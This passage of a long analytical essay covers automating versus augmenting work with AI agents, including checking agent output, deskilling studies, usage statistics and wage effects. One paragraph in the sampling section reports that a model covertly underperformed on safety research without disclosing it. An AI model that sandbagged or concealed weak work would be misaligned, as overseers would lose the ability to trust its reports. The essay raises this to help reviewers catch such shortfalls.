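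Physicists still had to choose the problems. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at judging which questions are interesting and at switching to an easier related question when the original proves too hard. The researchers say they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences. A person has to contribute these judgments before and during the work, because reviewing the final answer would be too late.

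### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a way to check an agent's work that doesn't require the reviewer to be better than the agent. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers with a total of 261 pages. One proves a case of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about class groups, which measure how far number systems beyond the ordinary integers are from having unique factorisation into primes. It shows that for one family of these systems, the average size of a certain part of the class group is exactly 2. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding case for the prime 3 in 1971, and this result settles it for 5.

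Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of AI agents, made the discovery and developed the proofs under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Pagano was the only human collaborator, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in the language of Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, and Lean accepted them.

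The physics tests used the experts' own solutions as the standard, and these turned out to contain errors. With Lean, people can know that the theorem holds without being able to find the proof or even follow it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. This is much less work than refereeing 261 pages, and she can do it well without matching the agents' ability.

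Checking is much harder without such a program. Early in 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems in a test called First Proof. OpenAI believed six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but Scientific American reported that mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of those six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's solutions appeared correct and that experts disagreed about one of six solutions from DeepMind.

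Writing a proof for Lean used to take so much human labour that mathematicians rarely did it for long arguments. Agents are removing this obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete, checkable proof of the theorem in about eleven days. An employer could likewise ask an agent for evidence that is easy to check, such as tests for a program or a link from each figure in a report to its source.

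Most knowledge work can be checked only partly in this way. The insurer's software can confirm that a settlement adds up and stays within the policy's limits, but it can't prove that the floor is parquet, so the assessor should spend her time on the photographs and leave the arithmetic to the software.

### Checking a sample

When no program can check the work and the agent produces more than anyone can read, a firm can check a random sample. The sample has to be larger than many managers would guess. If 2% of an agent's letters are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the wrong ones. The insurer would need to check about 300 letters and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.

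These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise a bad letter. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Weak work can be free of errors. For example, if an agent could have found three grounds for paying a claim but mentions only one, every sentence in its letter can still be true. To notice the shortfall, the reviewer needs to know what a good result would look like, so the insurer should have an expert or a different AI model handle some of the sampled claims from scratch.

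The problem may also affect only one kind of work. If complaints about the insurer's own mistakes make up 5% of the letters, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them, too few to show that the agent handles them worse than the rest. The insurer should sample each kind of letter separately. It should also pick the letters itself, after the agent has finished, rather than rely on the agent to flag doubtful ones. Confidence scores can help sort individual cases, but an agent that conceals poor work would not flag it.

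## The automation-augmentation paradox

When an insurer has an AI agent write its claim letters and an assessor check a sample of them, it automates one task and creates another in which a person works closely with a machine. If the assessor's corrections make the agent reliable enough, the insurer may automate most of the checking too. Raisch and Krakowski argue that such shifts are normal because automation and augmentation lead to each other over time and across linked tasks. They borrow "paradox" from management theory, where it means a lasting tension between two things that conflict but also depend on each other.

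Their paper began as a review of three business books: *The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014), *Only Humans Need Apply* (Davenport and Kirby, 2016) and *Human + Machine* (Daugherty and Wilson, 2018). All three advise firms to prefer augmentation, and the two later ones say it will also improve their performance. Davenport and Kirby's slogan is "don't automate, augment", while Daugherty and Wilson predict that the gains from automation will stall.

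According to the books, a firm can automate routine, well-structured work and should have people and machines do ambiguous work together. Raisch and Krakowski accept that a firm must choose between automation and augmentation for one task at one moment, since an insurer can't both consult its assessor on a decision and leave her out of it. Owners who want efficiency may also favour automation, while managers who might lose their jobs favour augmentation. But the books' advice treats the choice as if a firm made it only once for each task.

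### From augmentation to automation, and back

A firm can automate expense claims straight away because someone can write down the rules. Experts in hiring bankers or designing perfumes can't state everything they know, so they have to work with the machine. They supply examples with the right answers, the machine derives a model from them, and the experts check it for patterns that are only accidents of the data. After enough rounds, the model may be good enough to do the task without the experts.

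At JP Morgan Chase, experienced human resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find out what predicts a candidate's performance at the bank. They removed predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated candidate assessments.

The fragrance company Symrise took two years to automate the generation of ideas for new fragrances. Its system first searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients. The company's master perfumers then confirmed or rejected these links, added others and refined them. The system now proposes new formulas from a customer's requirements.

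An automated task can need people again when conditions change. A model trained on records of a bank's existing staff reflects the skills those people needed. If bankers now need advanced data science, the records contain little about it, so managers have to work through the problem with the model again.

The evidence for this return is weaker than the evidence for the move to automation. Both companies automated a task after a period of augmentation, but neither account shows people coming back to it. Raisch and Krakowski only predict that they will have to. They also rely on published accounts of the two companies rather than their own fieldwork, so we don't know how often the automated systems went wrong.

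### What happens to the neighbouring tasks

Automating a task can also augment the tasks around it. Before Symrise's system proposes formulas, the perfumers have to enter the customer's aims and limits, which they often revise after seeing the results. They then choose a formula by smell and experience and use the system to try different doses of each ingredient, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. JP Morgan Chase's managers likewise set the criteria and then select from the suggested candidates.

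Anthropic is a more recent example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, the hours worked by interactive AI agents exceeded employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have therefore taken on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, adds that 80% of delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI, occur because an agent is waiting for a person. Anthropic makes these agents and has organised its work around them, so most firms will not work this way yet.

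But automation can also spread to the next task instead of augmenting it. In the chain model of Demirer and colleagues, neighbouring steps go to the AI together because they can share one human check. Once software prices the damage, the assessor might work with it on the letter, as Raisch and Krakowski would expect, or let it write the letter too. Both can happen in the same process, with people working at the two ends of an automated chain. However, a longer chain still has only two ends, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more augmented work.

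### The vicious cycles and the way out

Raisch and Krakowski warn against committing to automation or augmentation alone. A firm that automates to cut costs forces its competitors to do the same, until none of them earns much from the work. Its experts leave or lose practice, and its formal rules discourage people from departing from the routine. When the firm needs to change the process, it may no longer have anyone who knows how.

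Augmentation can trap a firm too. It is expensive, it often fails, and a successful project is hard to copy because it depends on the particular people involved. Managers who have spent heavily on a failing project may try to justify the cost by spending more. An insurer could keep paying for workshops in which assessors work with claims software long after it should have automated the task or dropped the software.

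The alternative is a virtuous cycle in which automation frees people's time for augmentation, which in turn reveals what the firm can automate next. People give up tasks that machines do better and develop the skills in which they are still ahead. The bank UBS automated the reading and execution of clients' transfer requests, which had taken a banker 45 minutes each. Its investment bankers, helped by data scientists, used the time saved to develop trading strategies with a second AI system.

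For managers, the advice comes to this:

- Accept that the firm will need both approaches, and have data scientists and business managers discuss them together.
- Keep automated and augmented tasks distinct, so that the machine can search without people narrowing its options and people can then judge what it finds.
- Use the machine's results to challenge people's judgement, and people's feedback to challenge the machine.
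- Make people responsible for the whole process, since they check more carefully when they have to answer for the outcome.

Keeping some of the analyses independent can also expose bias. An automated system may apply the same prejudice in every case, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did to women applying for technical jobs. If managers work closely with a machine, it may learn their prejudices and then appear to confirm them. Similarly, the chatbot in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated the diagnoses of doctors who answered first.

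Raisch and Krakowski's main evidence for the benefits of combining automation and augmentation is Unilever, which automated the first assessment of job candidates and left the final selection to people working with AI. The company reported 16% more ethnic and gender diversity among new hires, hiring in two weeks instead of four months, and saving 70,000 person-days and £1 million a year. These savings amount to only about £14 per person-day, so either one of the figures is wrong or most of the time saved was not paid staff time. There is also no comparison with a similar company that automated everything.

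The advice is also hard to prove wrong, because the best balance between automation and augmentation depends, according to the paper, on a firm's expertise and surroundings. A firm that thrived with 95% of its tasks automated could still count as balanced. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This fits the view that automating a task changes the work next to it, but it doesn't show that every firm needs a lasting mixture of automation and augmentation.

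### Four limits of machines, five years later

Raisch and Krakowski called the tension a paradox only because they expected it to last. They thought four limits of machines would prevent the full automation of complex managerial work in the foreseeable future. As of December 2026, one of these limits is gone and the others are weaker.

Raisch and Krakowski describe machines as confined to one task, because they can't apply what they learned in one field to another and forget an old task when trained on a new one. This description doesn't fit current general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, extracted the numbers for a meta-analysis and also solved research problems in physics. Raisch and Krakowski expected managers to spend hours making sure that hiring decisions fit the business strategy, because the hiring system had no information about anything except hiring. A current model can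 read the strategy along with the applications.

Neither computers nor people can find exact solutions to complex problems in many cases. A machine therefore offers options that each ignore some real constraint, and a manager has to choose between them, but this alone doesn't make the manager the better judge. The manager's advantage is stronger when a relevant fact isn't recorded in any data, such as how a candidate would get on with the team. That advantage remains, though firms can reduce it by recording more. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates suggest that better AI nearly removes the gain from people and AI working together on fact-checking.

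AI's lack of senses and social skill now limits its use in much less office work, because language models can interpret images and hold a conversation, though they still can't smell a perfume. Anthropic surveyed Claude users from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to records of their usage. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement, awareness of context or reasoning about a situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These answers are opinions, and the respondents have an interest in remaining useful.

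**Machines have no purpose of their own.** People have to set a machine's objectives, and Raisch and Krakowski argue that only people can be responsible for the results. Agents now choose many intermediate goals, but the physicists working with them still had to decide which problems were worth solving. This limit may well last longest, since responsibility depends on law and custom as well as on what machines can do. But it guarantees people less work than the paper suggests. An insurer is responsible even for payments that no assessor sees, and it can keep "some level of involvement" by setting limits and checking a sample.

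### If the cycle runs only towards automation

A small calculation shows what the claim of persistence depends on. Suppose that each year a firm automates a share p of its augmented tasks, and brings people back to a share r of its automated ones. The mix stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens when

augmented share = r / (p + r)

If each year the firm automates 30% of its augmented tasks and has to bring people back to 10% of its automated ones, a quarter of its tasks will be augmented in the long run. If it brings people back to only 1%, the share falls to about 3%. These rates are invented, and the formula leaves out new kinds of work, which would raise the share if people are involved from the start. But the formula shows that augmentation can last only if people keep returning to automated tasks or new tasks keep arriving.

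General-purpose AI probably lowers r. JP Morgan Chase's system could look for new skills only after people had worked through new data with it. A manager can tell a language model in one sentence that the bank now needs data scientists. She would still have to test the model's choices, but she wouldn't have to spend a year training it.

If r is close to zero, augmentation is mostly a training period. Firms would still need it for tasks the machine has to learn from their experts, and those experts might hold back once they realised they were training a replacement. A model that could already do the task would shorten this period.

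Two workplaces moved towards automation over the roughly two years that researchers followed them. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists came to overrule their clot-detection software less often. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. Two years may be too short for conditions to change enough to bring people back, so these cases are stronger evidence that workplaces move towards automation than that they stay there.

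### Chess: a partnership that lost its lead

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards, people with computers could still beat computers alone. Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to examine positions deeply. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the story in *The Second Machine Age* as an example of how people could work with machines.

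The tournament is weaker evidence of synergy than its fame suggests, because nobody entered the winners' programs on the same computers without the two amateurs. We therefore can't tell how much the amateurs added. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared ordinary tournaments with ones in which people used chess programs. People still differed in how well they played with the programs, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their strength in ordinary chess. Playing with the programs thus created a new human skill and made the old one much less useful.

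Chess programs have since improved enormously. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, almost all games now end in draws, so it is hard to see what a person contributes. Chess is an extreme case because its rules never change, so no rule change makes people necessary again. Raisch and Krakowski similarly note that chess and go have explicit, stable goals and rules, unlike most management problems. The comparison with chess is therefore most worrying for people whose work also has stable rules and a clear measure of success.

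### Utah: a timetable for removing approval

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that plans the move to automation from the start. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages of supervision in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

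| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

This moves the AI from level 5 to about level 7 on the ten-step scale of automation. The early stage is more a test than a partnership, because the physician's main job is to check whether the AI can work without her.

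If she finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit is about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but not for drugs with more dangerous side effects. The stages depend on the number of patients, but a cycle that can also run backwards needs a trigger for requiring approval again. For example, the state could require it after a certain number of serious errors in the weekly sample, or whenever the company changes the model.

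### What the Anthropic Economic Index measures

Anthropic's Economic Index has published figures on automation and augmentation since early 2025. The figures cover conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and requests through its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude.

| Data from | Claude.ai, augmented | Claude.ai, automated | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | – |
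| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | sharply lower |

Use of Claude.ai appears to have swung to automation and then back, like a small version of the paradox, though much of the swing may come from how Anthropic measures it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) highlighted August as the first time automated use had exceeded augmented use.

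A Claude model assigns each conversation to one of five types, without researchers reading it. Two types count as automation:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- **Feedback loop:** the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed, such as asking for a more casual version of an email.

Three count as augmentation:

- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude work on a task together over several rounds.
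- **Learning:** the user asks for information or an explanation.
- **Validation:** the user asks for feedback on her own work.

These labels differ from Raisch and Krakowski's definitions. Someone who asks Claude to explain a tax rule counts as augmented even if she has no task of her own. An assessor who asks for a letter in one message counts as having automated the task, even if she then spends an hour rewriting the letter in another program. Only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were for work, so the split is also weak evidence of how employers organise jobs.

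The model that assigns the labels has also changed. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the August data and found that 49% of conversations were automated. When they reran the same data with the older Sonnet 3.7, they got 45%. If the share of conversations that fitted neither group stayed at about 4%, then roughly 51% were augmented, and automation had not overtaken augmentation. Anthropic (2026) classified the November data with a third model, Sonnet 4.5. The four-point fall in automation since August is therefore no larger than the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on the same data.

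Between August and November, Anthropic also added file creation, memory of earlier conversations and reusable instructions for particular workflows. The company suggests that these features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, but the data can't separate their effect from changes in who was using Claude or in how the classifier labelled conversations.

The API figures are also limited because each record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The classifier can't detect whether a person was involved earlier. In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code, its programming agent, had come to make up a large share of API traffic and that it splits a job into many small requests. Automation in the API fell sharply in the same data. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a shift in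 how workflows are classified. This is plausible, because a request from the middle of an agent's work may look like collaboration even if the person who started the work is no longer involved.

Tasks also move between the two services. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. If people develop a way of working in chat and then build it into software, that work no longer appears in the chat figures. The level of augmentation on Claude.ai could therefore stay steady while tasks keep moving into automation, the shift that Raisch and Krakowski describe.

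This may also explain why experienced users automate less than newer ones, when Anthropic had expected them to automate more. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and 3.6 points more likely to work on it with Claude over several rounds. They may have learned that collaboration gives better results, or moved their easily automated tasks elsewhere. Early adopters may also differ from later ones, and those who found Claude unhelpful have probably left.

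The June 2026 edition is still the latest, since in mid-November Anthropic's index page listed June 26 as its last update. Its main text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation to add to the table. Such a figure would not have been strictly comparable with earlier ones, because this edition replaces one-week samples with continuous ones and combines chat with Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks.

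The June edition shows how much the product matters. On a scale from 1 to 5, Anthropic rated Claude's freedom to make decisions 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The gap in autonomy was smaller but still present when all three products ran on a Sonnet model. Whether a writer automates or augments a blog post may therefore depend as much on which product she uses as on how well the AI writes.

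People also remained involved in the more valuable work. In chat and Cowork conversations, users took 1.53 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. This fits the view that automation and augmentation can grow together, but the data come from one period and from products designed for conversation. To test whether people return to automated work, researchers would need to follow the same tasks in the same firms for several years, across every product, and count how often tasks move from augmentation to automation and back.

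## What each model does to human skill

A task can move back from automation to augmentation only if someone still knows how to do it. People who check an AI's work need that knowledge too, and most of them gained it by doing the work the AI now does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits.

Designers of automatic control systems often saw the human operator as unreliable, yet they left her the tasks they didn't know how to automate. She had to watch the system and take over when something went wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the system is already behaving strangely, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. A claims assessor is in a similar position if software settles all the ordinary claims and leaves her only the unusual ones.

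Watching a machine is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how she can judge those decisions.

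Plant operators in 1983 had once run their plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely had to step in.

Experts may thus lose a skill, and beginners may never acquire it. But people may also learn from AI, and each of these effects needs separate evidence.

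### Do experts get worse?

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors averaged almost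 28 years' experience.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did nearly as many unaided examinations after the software arrived as before.

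The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. That difference could be chance, but a lower rate with the software is what one would expect if something had changed for all examinations. About two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose combined rate had been unusually high at 37.5%, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by themselves.

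The fall is worth taking seriously because differences in patients' age and sex do not explain it. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that this kind of evidence can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

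| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, but the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase and might have been expected to improve, so the trial could have missed it if AI held them back.

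Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the effect is temporary, the Polish doctors could still find adenomas as well as ever, but tried less hard on the days without AI.

### Do beginners still learn?

The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is stronger, because researchers have tested this in randomised experiments. One of the largest is Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the setting: nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, in about fifty classrooms, had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but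 not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who had no AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Hints only | 127% more | No difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both groups with AI were learning more. The students also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Limiting the AI to hints prevented the harm, but students who got hints did no better on the test, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems.

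People learning at work may suffer the same loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

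The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Programmers also need to find errors when they check code that an AI has written.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks with the library. The participants had also been told to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged them from studying the AI's code. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents. Some participants spent minutes working out what to ask the chatbot, which may have helped them understand the task, and an agent requires less of this work.

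### Asking for answers or for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmers did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
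| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their code were slow and learned the least. These groups were tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

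Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a larger sample in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, adults recruited online worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had had access to the AI solved 71% of these final problems, compared with 77% for the others (p = 0.019).

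Most people in the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it. Simply having access to an unused AI can't have improved their fractions, so these people were probably more able or motivated to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. A pretest of three easy problems found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too short to rule one out.

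The overall gap of six points does not have this weakness, because the researchers assigned the AI at random. But the gap may reflect effort as much as learning, since nobody earned more for a correct answer and losing the AI could have been annoying. In their first experiment, people who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although a flaw in how the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated the difference. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was not significant.

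Records of real practice suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the researchers associate with AI was linked to slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. These contests ban AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The users chose how to practise, so the elite may also just learn well under any conditions.

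### Learning from the AI

People can also learn from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 human customer support agents at a firm that sells business software. An assistant based on GPT-3 monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The firm introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not have it yet.

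With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to gain from their own advice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at Alibaba, similarly found that customers' ratings rose most for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest.

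The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers check whether agents had learned from it or only worked faster while using it. During these outages, agents finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before getting the assistant. The improvement was small for agents who had used it for a month and larger after three months. It appeared in agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the start, but not in those who had mostly ignored them.

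This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning. Outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them, not whether the agent solved the problem. Chat times also fell more during outages than while the assistant was working, when they fell by 10% to 15%. Agents are unlikely to work faster without help than with it, so customers probably brought somewhat different problems during the outages.

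Still, support agents might have learned where the Turkish students did not, because they had to decide whether to use each suggestion and the customer's reply soon showed whether it had worked. They could also pick up a good phrase or a useful question by imitation, whereas copying the answer to a maths problem doesn't teach the method. Students can learn from AI when it explains the method. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help.

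Other skills last only while people have the tool. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton". Consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after they lost access. The same may be true of the Procter & Gamble researchers who wrote more commercially balanced proposals with AI, since that experiment measured what they produced with it. We know even less about AI that acts as a full team member. A person gets feedback when it objects to her reasoning, but she loses practice when it does the analysis for the group.

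The best support agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The firm trains the assistant on these agents' conversations, so their growing reliance on it may leave fewer new solutions in its training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline in new solutions during their study.

### Keeping people in practice

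Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. The insurer could similarly have its assessors price some claims without the software. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the fall in detection, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Unaided work might help more if someone reviewed those cases and told the doctors what they had missed.

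An employer that schedules practice without AI may get much less of it than planned. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35% and 25% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in the second study despite explicit warnings.

Asking for a person's judgement before showing her the AI's gives her practice on every case. She also gets immediate feedback, which is useful if the AI is usually right. But medical trials of this arrangement measured doctors' accuracy with AI, not how well they worked without it months later. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps when they answered first.

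Designers can change the AI instead. Hints protected the Turkish students from harm, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their own thinking led them to leave less of it to an AI assistant. Whether this preserves skill over years of work is still unknown. A good trial would randomly assign professionals to different arrangements and test all of them without AI after six months or a year.

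Employers need such tests too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and can't show whether they are forming new ones. The insurer's records might show junior assessors settling claims as accurately as senior ones, even though most of the accuracy comes from the software.

### When does losing a skill matter?

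A firm doesn't need to preserve every skill. Bainbridge's advice depended on what happens when the machine fails. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, so nobody needs the skill to run it by hand. If people have several minutes to work out what is wrong, their skill is valuable. If they have only seconds, even an expert is too slow, so the safeguards have to be automatic.

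Suppose an insurer's software gets 5% of claims wrong, an assessor in practice gets 15% wrong, and one out of practice gets 25% wrong. Keeping an assessor in practice by having her settle a tenth of all claims without the software would add one error per hundred claims. Suppose also that the insurer needs her skill only when the software is down, and only for 1% of claims, because most can wait a day for it to come back. Her practice would then prevent just one error per thousand claims, so the insurer should let the skill go.

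But suppose she also checks the software's work on the other 90% of claims, and catches 40% of its errors if she has kept up her pricing skills but only 10% if she hasn't. Practice then prevents about 1.4 more errors per hundred claims, which is more than it adds. These numbers are invented, but they show why it may be worth preserving the skill needed to check an AI even when it isn't worth preserving the skill needed to replace it. The insurer could also reduce the errors that practice adds by showing her the software's figure after she has priced a claim but before she settles it.

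The value of human checking falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the remaining ones are harder for people to spot. It also falls when a program can do the checking, as with proofs written in Lean. It remains high where conditions change and the firm may have to redesign the work, because a firm that has lost its experts can get stuck in the vicious cycle that Raisch and Krakowski describe.

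Even within one job, some skills matter more than others. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the concepts. They left out questions about writing code, partly because a programmer can easily correct syntax with AI or a web search. The insurer's assessors could likewise forget the price of laminate per square metre, which the software can look up, as long as they can still tell laminate from parquet in a photograph.

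## What the choice means for firms, jobs and pay

Software can remove most of the extra pay an employer would offer for a skill, even if the skill is still useful. Suppose an experienced assessor settles ten claims a day, while a trainee who earns €35,000 a year settles five. The insurer saves money by employing the experienced assessor as long as she costs less than €70,000. Then it buys software that lets her settle 12 claims a day and the trainee 11, with equally good decisions. Both are more productive, but she is now worth only about €38,200 to the insurer, because trainees could settle the same number of claims for that sum.

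The example assumes that the insurer can hire as many trainees as it wants. If insurers have to compete for them, trainees' pay will rise, and so will hers. Whether augmentation raises someone's pay therefore depends both on how much she produces and on how many other people could do the job with AI. In customer support, where AI suggestions helped novices far more than the best agents, experience may already be worth less to employers.

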